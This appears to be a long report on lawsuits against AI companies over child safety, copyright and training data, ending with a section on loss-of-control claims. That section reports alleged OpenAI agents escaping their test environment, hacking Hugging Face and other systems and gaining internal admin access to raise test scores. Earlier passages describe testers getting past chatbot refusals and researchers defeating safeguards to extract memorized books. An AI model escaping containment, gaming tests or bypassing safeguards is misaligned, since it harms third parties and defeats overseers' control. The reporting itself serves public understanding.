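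Oregon's suit shows why a new safeguard may not end a company's legal trouble. If an alert never reaches a parent, the state can cite another broken promise. The company therefore has reason to test its safeguards carefully before advertising them, though a cautious company could also promise less.

In a proposed federal class action filed the day before the eight states sued, a mother and her two children accuse OpenAI of improperly acquiring children's data. In the October suits, states make similar claims and say that OpenAI did not take appropriate steps to find out which users were children. To answer these complaints, OpenAI would need to identify minors more reliably, which would reduce adults' privacy.

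### What other companies did

If lawsuits were the main reason chatbots became safer, the companies that families sued would probably have changed more than other companies, but the evidence that they did is mixed.

The *Garcia* suit did not stop Google from seeking younger users for its chatbot, Gemini. Google was a defendant because of its connection with Character.AI, not over Gemini. In May 2025, while defending the case, it began to offer Gemini to children under 13 through accounts that parents manage, with added filters and parental settings.

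Meta changed its chatbots after a leak. In August 2025 Reuters published internal guidelines that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. After senators demanded answers, the company said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. In October it announced that parents would be able to block AI characters and see summaries of the topics their children discussed. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version.

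None of these changes followed a prominent family lawsuit over a Meta chatbot. But Meta was facing thousands of claims over young people's use of social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). It suspended the characters shortly before a trial in New Mexico, and in March, courts there and in California found social media companies liable for harm to minors. Meta's lawyers had good reason to avoid a new controversy over children.

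Anthropic requires users of its Claude chatbot to be at least 18, and it had this rule before Garcia sued Character.AI. The rule reduces the company's exposure to suits by parents, so fear of liability may have influenced it, but no lawsuit over a chatbot and a teenager's death can explain it, because there hadn't been a prominent one yet. The rule works only if Anthropic detects the teenagers who ignore it.

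Elon Musk's xAI took longer to act. The *Garcia* suit evidently did not deter it from introducing flirtatious animated companions in its Grok app nine months later, in July 2025. In January 2026 it restricted Grok's image tools after users' sexualized deepfakes of women and children led to investigations and public outrage. Tennessee teenagers sued over such images in March, too late to have caused the restriction.

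Character.AI fits the view that lawsuits have the most effect, and OpenAI partly does. Meta and Anthropic restricted teenagers' use without a family first suing over their chatbots. Google and xAI show that a suit against one company may do little to restrain another. Because the comparison covers only six companies with very different products, it can't give a precise estimate of what lawsuits achieved.

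### Whether the replies improved

New rules do not necessarily make a chatbot much safer, but OpenAI has reported improvements in how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In October 2025 it said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians on these responses. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader judged that an updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version released in August. Clinicians who compared replies found about half as many unsatisfactory ones from the updated model as from GPT-4o.

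These are substantial improvements, but OpenAI chose the conversations and set the standards. It deliberately used hard cases, so the figures don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. They also cover users of all ages. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, which suggests that it is sometimes hard to judge whether an answer is good.

Outside tests were less encouraging. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online harm, published results from researchers who had posed as 13-year-olds. They wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, collected 1,200 replies from ChatGPT's underlying model, and classified 53% of them as harmful. When the chatbot refused, the researchers could often get an answer by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation.

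CCDH published another test in October, with 120 prompts, and judged 53% of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. The newer model's worse result is some evidence against the view that the Raine suit quickly made ChatGPT safer, although OpenAI had finished most of the work on GPT-5 before the suit. CCDH also collected these replies through the interface for software developers, which lacks some of the ChatGPT app's protections, and OpenAI said the test missed its latest improvements. Neither CCDH test shows what a teenager with parental controls would have seen.

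In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts and parental controls where they could. All four companies had improved their chatbots' replies to explicit statements about suicide and self-harm. But the chatbots still missed signs of other mental illnesses and became less reliable in long conversations, and the testers judged all of them unsafe for teenagers seeking mental-health support. The testers did not report a single failure rate. Replies improved even at companies that families had not sued over these chatbots, which suggests that something besides a lawsuit against each developer contributed to the changes.

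In March 2026, CNN and CCDH tested how chatbots handled violence rather than self-harm. Researchers posed as teenagers planning attacks, and eight of ten chatbots usually helped them. Claude discouraged them most consistently. At least on this kind of request, then, Anthropic did better than several companies that had faced more pressure from families.

The Habib family's suit provides the most serious evidence against OpenAI's safeguards because Mathias died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls, published its under-18 rules, begun using age prediction and withdrawn GPT-4o. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork. The San Francisco Focal reports that, according to the complaint, when Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts in late March, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and it romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers.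 OpenAI may dispute this account, and one case cannot show how often the safeguards fail. But if the account is accurate, a 15-year-old could still have the kind of conversation that the Raines had sued over eight months earlier.

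## Whether copyright lawsuits changed training data

Copyright lawsuits have changed how some AI companies obtain books and music, but have had much less visible effect on the text companies collect from the web. The ruling behind the largest settlement lets a company train on a book without the author's permission, as long as it doesn't build a library of pirated copies. A company can therefore cut its legal risk and still train on the same books by changing where it gets them.

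### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in August 2024. In 2021 and 2022 the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections, including Library Genesis (LibGen). It kept them in a "central library", from which its staff chose books for training.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled separately on each thing Anthropic had done with the books:

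- Training Claude on them was fair use. Alsup considered this highly transformative, because the model learned from the books in order to write something new. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave copies of their books to users.
- Buying printed books, scanning them and discarding the paper was also fair use, because each scan replaced a copy that Anthropic owned.
- Downloading pirated books and keeping them in the library was not fair use. Buying the same book later did not undo the infringement.

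Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated library in December 2025, with potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). In August 2025, the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026, after Alsup retired.

The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Dividing $1.5 billion by 482,000 gives a slightly higher figure, $3,112. Statutory damages for the same books could have been far larger:

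| Basis | Per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Usual statutory minimum | $750 | $361.5 million |
| Settlement | $3,112 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum without willful infringement | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $72.3 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the usual minimum of $750 per book, and 2% of the maximum. Some authors objected that this was too little, but the judge said they had not realistically weighed the risks of a trial. The settlement covered 482,000 books, down from seven million downloads, partly because many files were duplicates and partly because the class included only books registered with the Copyright Office in time. At the $750 minimum, seven million books would have cost $5.25 billion.

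The first payments went out in late November. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports payments of $2,203.56 per book for nearly 450,000 books. According to the official settlement website, that is about 70% of each award, and the rest will follow when Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund. By default, an author with a traditional publisher gets half.

*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) notes that Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. Any legal obligation to preserve evidence takes precedence, which could delay the deletion because some authors and publishers left the settlement and are still suing. Anthropic doesn't have to destroy or retrain any model. The settlement covers only past conduct, so it doesn't give Anthropic a license to train on the books in future.

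After the approval, Anthropic's deputy general counsel told Reuters that Alsup's ruling that training on books is fair use "remains the law today". That is too strong, because the ruling does not bind other judges, and one of them criticized it within two days.

### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria, who sits in the same court as Alsup, ruled for Meta on training but said that such training would be illegal in many circumstances. He thought Alsup had paid too little attention to how training affects the market for authors' work.

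Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm that market. A model could reproduce the books, but the authors' expert could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words of any of them. Training without a license could also deprive authors of license fees, but Chhabria considered this argument circular, because an author is owed a fee only if the use is not fair. He took the third possibility, called market dilution, much more seriously. A model trained on books can help people produce huge numbers of competing books, which could reduce demand for the originals even if the new books share no sentences with them.

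Suppose a gardening guide sells 10,000 copies a year. A company then trains a chatbot on it and thousands of similar books, people use the chatbot to write 500 cheap guides, and sales of the original fall to 6,000. None of the new guides copies a sentence from it. Under the usual test, the author would struggle to show that any of them had replaced hers, but under Chhabria's reasoning the 4,000 lost sales could count against fair use. He thought little-known writers were more at risk than famous ones, whose readers want a book by that particular author.

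One weakness of the theory is that it is hard to say how many of the author's lost sales resulted from copying her book, since the chatbot could probably have written gardening guides without it. The plaintiffs in Chhabria's case had also barely argued the theory and offered no real evidence for it, so they lost. They still had a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them.

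Market dilution is now a major issue in the litigation against OpenAI. Rijo reports that OpenAI quoted 20 outside briefs supporting fair use, including one from the US government, and that several of them dispute market dilution. If the judge accepts the theory, a publisher could win without showing that ChatGPT reproduces its articles. Companies would then have a stronger reason to license what they train on, because filters that stop a chatbot from reproducing text would not protect them.

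### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. ROSS Intelligence was a start-up that wanted to compete with Westlaw. It had first asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

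ROSS then paid a contractor for about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judges' opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. Many of the questions came from Westlaw's headnotes. The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the opinions, and found that no reasonable juror could deny that 2,243 of them had been copied.

ROSS never showed the headnotes to its customers. Its software answered questions by quoting judges' opinions, which are not copyrighted. But ROSS advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and ruled that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair use.

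Two parts of the reasoning could help plaintiffs suing chatbot makers. The court treated training as an intermediate step toward a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). A chatbot company therefore can't assume that training is transformative merely because a machine reads the text. The court also gave weight to the market for licensing headnotes as training data, which it found was developing rapidly. Mills notes that Thomson Reuters had not licensed its headnotes to others and was only training its own products on them. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost training licenses, so the courts now disagree on a question that could be worth billions of dollars.

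Other parts are harder to apply to chatbots. The court stressed that ROSS's software was not generative, whereas Alsup found fair use mainly because a chatbot can write something new. ROSS also copied from a direct competitor to build a product that did much the same job. A novelist can hardly say that about a general-purpose chatbot, though a publisher of legal or medical reference works might. And the Third Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not in New York or California, where the most important chatbot cases are.

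Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the copyright owners' view of the ruling. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group that favors broad access to books, argues that the court erred on the rule that copyright shouldn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The ruling came too late to change ROSS's training data because the company had shut down in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

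### The Times, music and film cases

Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the combined cases against OpenAI, including the New York Times suit, has not yet ruled on fair use. In November 2026 he accepted 56 briefs from outside parties. Hendrix reports that the economist Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief supporting the publishers, and that the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed one supporting OpenAI.

OpenAI mainly argues that the publishers confuse training with web search. ChatGPT can discuss today's news because it searches the web, according to the October filing summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If Stein accepts this argument, readers who ask ChatGPT for the news instead of visiting the Times would be evidence of harm from web search but not from training.

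Music publishers have two cases against Anthropic. The older one, from October 2023, concerns the lyrics of 499 songs. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) describes the publishers' request to win that case without a trial. They argue that both the training and Claude's reproduction of lyrics infringed their rights. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces.

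Judge Eumi Lee sounded undecided in October. At one hearing she suggested that AI "mash-ups" of lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

The newer suit concerns more than 20,000 songs and seeks $3 billion, which equals the maximum of $150,000 per work for 20,000 works. A judge dismissed the publishers' claims on November 4 but let them amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

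The older music case has already affected what Claude can output. In January 2025, with Judge Lee's approval, Anthropic agreed to keep its filters against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. The agreement is binding, but it doesn't restrict the training data. That March, Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics while the case continued.

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Their complaints rely heavily on pictures of famous characters such as Darth Vader and Superman, so the studios have much stronger evidence of copying in the output than the plaintiffs in *Bartz* had. Midjourney still maintains that training on copyrighted work is legal, and in November 2026 it was among the companies that filed briefs supporting OpenAI.

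### European rulings

European judges have disagreed about whether a trained model contains the works it learned from. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case about nine songs. ChatGPT could reproduce much of their lyrics in response to simple requests. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, that storing them this way was copying, and that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not allow it. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output. OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

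A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about images. Getty Images argued that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an infringing copy of its photographs. The judge disagreed because the model did not store the photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it had too little evidence that the training took place in Britain. A company can thus avoid part of a country's copyright law by training elsewhere, so it has a reason to move the training instead of changing the data.

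The two results differ in large part because GEMA could show lyrics coming out of the model. A company that wants to avoid the Munich result has to stop its models from memorizing songs, or at least from reciting them. It can still train on songs if the model retains only general patterns, although German songwriters can opt out of commercial text mining.

### Pirated and purchased books

The clearest documented change involves books, but most of it came before the best-known lawsuit. According to Alsup's opinion, Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, in February 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world". The company then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often used, and scanned them. Bartz filed that suit six months after Turvey arrived, so it cannot have prompted the purchases.

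Fear of being sued probably did change training data. According to the court's opinion, which draws on the company's internal records, Anthropic had become "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". By early 2024, authors had sued OpenAI and Meta, and the music publishers had sued Anthropic. But Anthropic kept its pirated library when it started buying books, and only the settlement led to the library's deletion.

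Even earlier, OpenAI deleted two datasets of LibGen books in 2022, the year before authors began to sue it. OpenAI and the authors have argued in court over why, and the reason remains unclear. If lawyers advised the deletion, the threat of litigation was enough to change the company's data. But OpenAI may simply have stopped using the files, in which case copyright had little to do with it.

Meta, by contrast, gave up on licensing books before authors sued and used pirated copies from LibGen instead. Chhabria's opinion describes discussions at the company about spending up to $100 million on licenses, an effort Meta dropped in 2023 after finding that publishers often did not hold the rights it needed. The three companies' conduct suggests that a general fear of copyright claims did not reliably keep pirated books out of training data. The $1.5 billion settlement gives companies a much stronger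 reason to avoid pirated books.

Alsup's ruling gives AI companies less reason to pay authors. It lets a company train on a cheap used copy, whose sale earns the author nothing. HarperCollins agreed in 2024 to license some nonfiction titles for AI training for three years at $5,000 each, with half going to the author. Anthropic's $3,112 per book was punishment for piracy. Unless a higher court disagrees with Alsup, a company that buys its copies avoids both that payment and the license fee.

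### Licensed news and music

Companies have signed many licensing deals since 2023, but only some cover training. A display license lets a chatbot show or summarize articles in its answers. The chatbot can do this by looking the articles up, so the deal may not add anything to its training data.

| Deal | Announced | What it covers | Had the owner sued this company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press and OpenAI | July 2023 | Training on part of the archive | No |
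| Axel Springer and OpenAI | December 2023 | Training and display | No |
| Agence France-Presse and Mistral | January 2025 | Display | No |
| Washington Post and OpenAI | April 2025 | Display | No |
| New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | Training and display | No, but it had sued OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Universal Music and Udio | October 2025 | Training and a new music service | Yes |
| Warner Music and Suno | November 2025 | Training and new models | Yes |

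The news deals are weak evidence that lawsuits changed training data. OpenAI signed with the Associated Press and Axel Springer before the Times sued it. Some companies may have paid to avoid a suit, and the Times had negotiated with OpenAI for months before going to court. But news is also useful to a chatbot, so a company has a reason to pay for quick, reliable access to new articles even if it can train on old ones for free. Amazon reportedly pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year, though the share that covers training is not public.

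Publishers are still suing AI companies as well as signing deals with them. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026), which tracks both, led its November update with suits by US newspapers against Brave Software and by Canadian publishers against Anthropic. Mills reports that the Canadian publishers accuse Anthropic of copying their articles and getting around technical barriers on their sites.

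The music lawsuits provide better evidence. The major record labels sued Suno and Udio, which generate songs, in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Udio almost immediately stopped letting users download their songs. Warner settled with both companies in November. Udio promised a new service trained on licensed music, and Suno said it would replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026.

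The download restriction is a documented change in the product, while the licensed models were promises about future training. Still, these promises closely match the issues in the lawsuits. The labels had complained about unlicensed training, both defendants had admitted or nearly admitted to it, and the settlements provided for licenses. A competitor's example suggests, however, that lawsuits weren't the only reason to license training data. ElevenLabs launched a music generator trained on licensed data in August 2025, although the major labels had not sued it. It may have learned from Suno's and Udio's legal trouble, or wanted business customers who would worry about being sued themselves.

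### Web crawling and opt-outs

For web pages, which make up most of the text that language models train on, AI companies have mainly offered ways to opt out. In August 2023 OpenAI explained how websites could block its crawler, the program that collects pages, by adding an instruction to a file called robots.txt. Google offered a similar control for AI training the following month. Both controls came after authors began suing OpenAI in June 2023 but before The New York Times sued.

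Many publishers used these controls. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind three large collections of web text. In a single year, sites used robots.txt to restrict about 5% of all the text in one collection, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. These figures measure what website owners requested and don't show whether every crawler complied. An opt-out also doesn't remove an article from a model already trained on it.

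OpenAI says it went further than obeying opt-outs. In its October filing, it told the court that it had used data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, and had filtered out the publishers' sites with a blocklist, according to PayAuthors. It also denied bypassing paywalls. A blocklist would change the training data, but OpenAI is making these claims in its own defense, and the significance of the change depends heavily on when the filtering began and whether it covered copies of articles on other sites.

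In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators choose whether the company could train on their work. OpenAI planned to release it by 2025 but missed that date. The planned tool was much more ambitious than robots.txt, which doesn't help a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's websites.

The opt-outs may well be a response to European law rather than to lawsuits. Since 2019 an EU directive has let copyright owners opt their works out of commercial text mining, and the EU's 2025 code of practice for AI developers commits those who sign its copyright chapter to respect robots.txt. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused. A Swiss public project, Apertus, went further in 2025 by applying websites' current opt-outs to pages it had collected years earlier. Nobody had sued Apertus, so its developers chose this stricter rule for other reasons,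 including European law.

Anthropic's filings suggest that the basic method has changed little. In September 2026 it told Judge Lee that building a general-purpose model had required collecting essentially all the text publicly available on the web, and that the lyrics were a by-product (PayAuthors, *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text*, 2026). The publishers had argued that if Anthropic had no particular need for their lyrics, as it claimed, it had no good reason to copy them (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026).

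This argument puts Anthropic in a difficult position, because saying that lyrics are valuable for training strengthens the case for paying for them, but if they are worthless, it would lose little by leaving them out. Its best answer is that a company can't easily sort billions of pages by owner, so having to license each one would make it impossible to train a model on them. But filters that can recognize lyrics in Claude's replies might also find many of them in its training data.

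### Synthetic and openly licensed text

Synthetic data is text that an AI model writes for another model to learn from. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a small model released in December 2024, mostly on synthetic data. Its researchers said synthetic text could present reasoning in clear steps, which makes it easier to learn from. They did not present it as a way to avoid lawsuits, and the limited supply of good human writing gives developers another strong reason to use it.

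Synthetic text may not solve the copyright problem either. Microsoft's researchers generated theirs from passages in web pages, books and code, using models trained on human writing. A publisher could still object to that earlier copying.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, made a change that is easier to connect with copyright. In 2020 it released the Pile, a training dataset that included nearly 200,000 pirated books. In June 2025 it and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under an open license. Two models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's similarly sized models from 2023. That result is respectable for small models, but it doesn't show that a company could build one of today's strongest models using only such text.

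When EleutherAI released the dataset, its director, Stella Biderman, wrote that copyright suits "have not meaningfully changed data sourcing practices", although they had made companies more secretive. The later *Bartz* settlement and music deals count against that claim, but it still seems largely right about web text.

### Whether newer models reproduce less

A company could respond to a copyright suit by making its models less likely to repeat the works at issue while still training on them. Researchers test this by measuring memorization, which occurs when a model has stored training text precisely enough to reproduce long passages.

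*Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of a book publicly downloadable models can reproduce. It counts short passages that a model would reproduce at least half the time. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, the figure was 42% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in July 2024, and about 4% for a similarly large Llama model released in February 2023. Kadrey and the other writers sued Meta between the two releases. The newer model trained on roughly ten times as much text, which may have included more copies of the book or quotations from it.

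The results for most books were very different. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Kadrey, the newer model's figure was only 0.13%. An average across all books would therefore hide the few that a model has memorized almost entirely, and a famous author may have a much better claim than an obscure one. This complicates class actions, in which one ruling is supposed to settle everyone's claim.

*Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models, which have safeguards against reciting books. In the most successful attempts, the researchers recovered about 96% of the same *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. All four models came out within a few months of each other in 2025, so age can't explain the differences. The researchers were trying to recover the book, and in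 some cases they had to defeat safeguards to do so. The results show that Claude could contain nearly a whole novel while its filters kept ordinary users from seeing it.

OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in a sample of 20 million conversations between ChatGPT and ordinary users, which OpenAI had to provide in discovery. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 cases. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. The low rate supports OpenAI's claim that few people use ChatGPT to read articles for free, but it can't show how much text the model has stored, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to reproduce news articles.

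There is no good evidence that newer models memorize less, and the Llama comparison suggests they memorize more. However, neither study covers the models that companies were selling in late 2026, and results from one popular book don't establish a trend. Companies have clearly put more effort into filtering output. Filtering has the advantage that companies can add it to a finished model, whereas removing a book from the training data means retraining the model.

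The distinction may matter in future cases. Alsup ruled as he did partly because the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies. A judge who followed the Munich court could find that the stored text is itself a copy, and output filters would then not be enough.

### Filtering out dangerous material

Some companies also remove text from training data because it could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI filtered material on biological, chemical and nuclear dangers from the training data of gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025 for anyone to download. It did this to reduce the risk of misuse, not for copyright reasons. Users can modify downloadable models, which makes safeguards added after training less reliable.

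*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well filtering training data works by comparing models trained on ordinary data with models trained on data from which text related to biological threats had been removed. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The filtered models knew much less about biological threats but did about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments). But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering offers less protection for a model that can search the web.

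Anthropic ran a similar experiment that August. Filtering the training data reduced a model's accuracy on questions about weapons by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, with no significant loss on other tasks. No publisher or songwriter had asked for this work, and the reason for doing it didn't depend on copyright.

Filtering for copyright and filtering for dangerous content can share some tools. Records of where each document came from help a company find a publisher's articles and trace a dangerous paper to its source. But the two kinds of filtering mostly need to remove different documents. A company could follow copyright law perfectly and still train on a licensed virology textbook that a safety team would want to leave out, or on a public-domain government report about nerve agents. Deleting LibGen would remove some dangerous scientific texts along with the novels, but a company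 could legally buy the same texts and scan them.

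## How loss-of-control claims reached the courts

People who warned about loss of control spent years addressing companies and legislators. In the second half of 2026, they and several state governments also took the issue to court. Most of these plaintiffs cited an attack that OpenAI admitted its agents had carried out, and they relied on ordinary laws against hacking, deceptive business practices and public nuisances. An attempt to put the danger of extinction before a jury had failed a few months earlier.

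### The testimony a judge excluded

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, sued his former partners for turning the nonprofit into a for-profit company. His lawyers planned to call Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, as a witness. On April 30, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told them that Russell could discuss risks she had found credible, but not "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

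The judge's main reason was relevance. Evidence is relevant if it helps a jury decide a fact that a claim depends on. Musk's claims concerned a charitable trust, so the jury had to consider whether OpenAI's leaders had misused charitable donations. The probability that AI will kill everyone has little bearing on that. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," the judge said. Federal judges can also exclude relevant testimony that is likely to distract a jury, and she said she would not let the trial get "sidetracked".

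Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the danger of AI was relevant to the case. OpenAI presented itself as a company that would protect people from dangerous AI, and Musk had testified that he conceived it partly because AI "could also kill everyone". The argument has some force, because a charity's purpose matters in a case about whether its leaders betrayed it. But the founders could tell the jury what they had believed, and the jury did not need an expert to say whether they were right.

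The ruling left open whether another court could hear such evidence, and Gonzalez Rogers said a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity. Musk lost his case in May, when the jury found he had waited too long to sue and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises or address AI's dangers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

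In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the test environment that was supposed to contain them and attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports allegations that roughly 700 agents took part and that they reached some of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. They also obtained confidential information, including login credentials. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports the allegation that the agents broke in to get data that would raise their test scores.

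OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Other incidents then came to light, including access to Australian government websites and a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software code. California alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

The attack removed one obstacle that had kept loss-of-control claims out of court, because lawyers could now name a company, Hugging Face, that OpenAI's agents had harmed. OpenAI had also published an account of what the agents did, but Hugging Face did not sue.

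### Rogue agents in child-safety suits

The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI on June 1, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack, so none of the state's claims could have been based on that attack. The complaint accused the company of deceiving the public about a chatbot that addicted minors and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. According to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, the state brought ten counts: four of deceptive or unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two under product liability law, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

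On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan (2026) in *Stop calling it safe*. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* says the underlying suit accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. Florida was thus using a suit about harm to young people to seek control over AI development.

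Florida's request for a ban on minors is easier to justify than its request for a halt in development. A temporary injunction usually requires the state to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. Florida can connect a ban on minors to injuries in its original complaint, but for a halt it would have to argue that untested future models threaten Floridians in a similar way. Location also complicates a halt, because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and an order to stop building models would mostly affect work outside Florida. The state filed its motion in Highlands County, in central Florida, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026), and its complaint asked the court to stop OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida".

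The eight states that sued on October 14 also combined claims about harm to children with claims about rogue agents. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, had already taken an interest in the agents in August, when Iowa and 14 other states demanded transparency from OpenAI about the hack (1430 KASI, *Iowa, 14 Other States Asking for Transparency, Accountability, From Open AI*, 2026). But when Bird announced Iowa's lawsuit, she spoke about children. She quoted Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and replied that the attorneys general refused to accept that (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026).

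The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and Bernard and Hendrix describe how the other allegations support it. Besides citing the age ratings and the unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research, the states say that OpenAI used its nonprofit status to look safer than it was. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence and gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack as evidence that agents can commit computer crimes or act against the user's intentions.

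Loss of control appears to be a small part of the states' case. Most of the harms that Bernard and Hendrix describe come from conversations with a chatbot. In *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*, Campbell (2026) similarly presents the recent trouble with agents as one end of a range of complaints that starts with ChatGPT's design. California's complaint, which a different attorney general filed a month later, emphasizes loss of control instead. Seven of its first nine paragraphs concern agents that escaped OpenAI's control or the safeguards that should have contained them, and none of the nine mentions children.

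Still, consumer-protection law gives the states a fairly simple way to use the attack. Suppose a company tells customers in June that it constantly watches its experimental agents, when some of them have been on the internet unnoticed for weeks. The statement is misleading even if no agent accesses a computer in Iowa. The state has to prove what the company said and what was true at the time, but not how dangerous AI might become.

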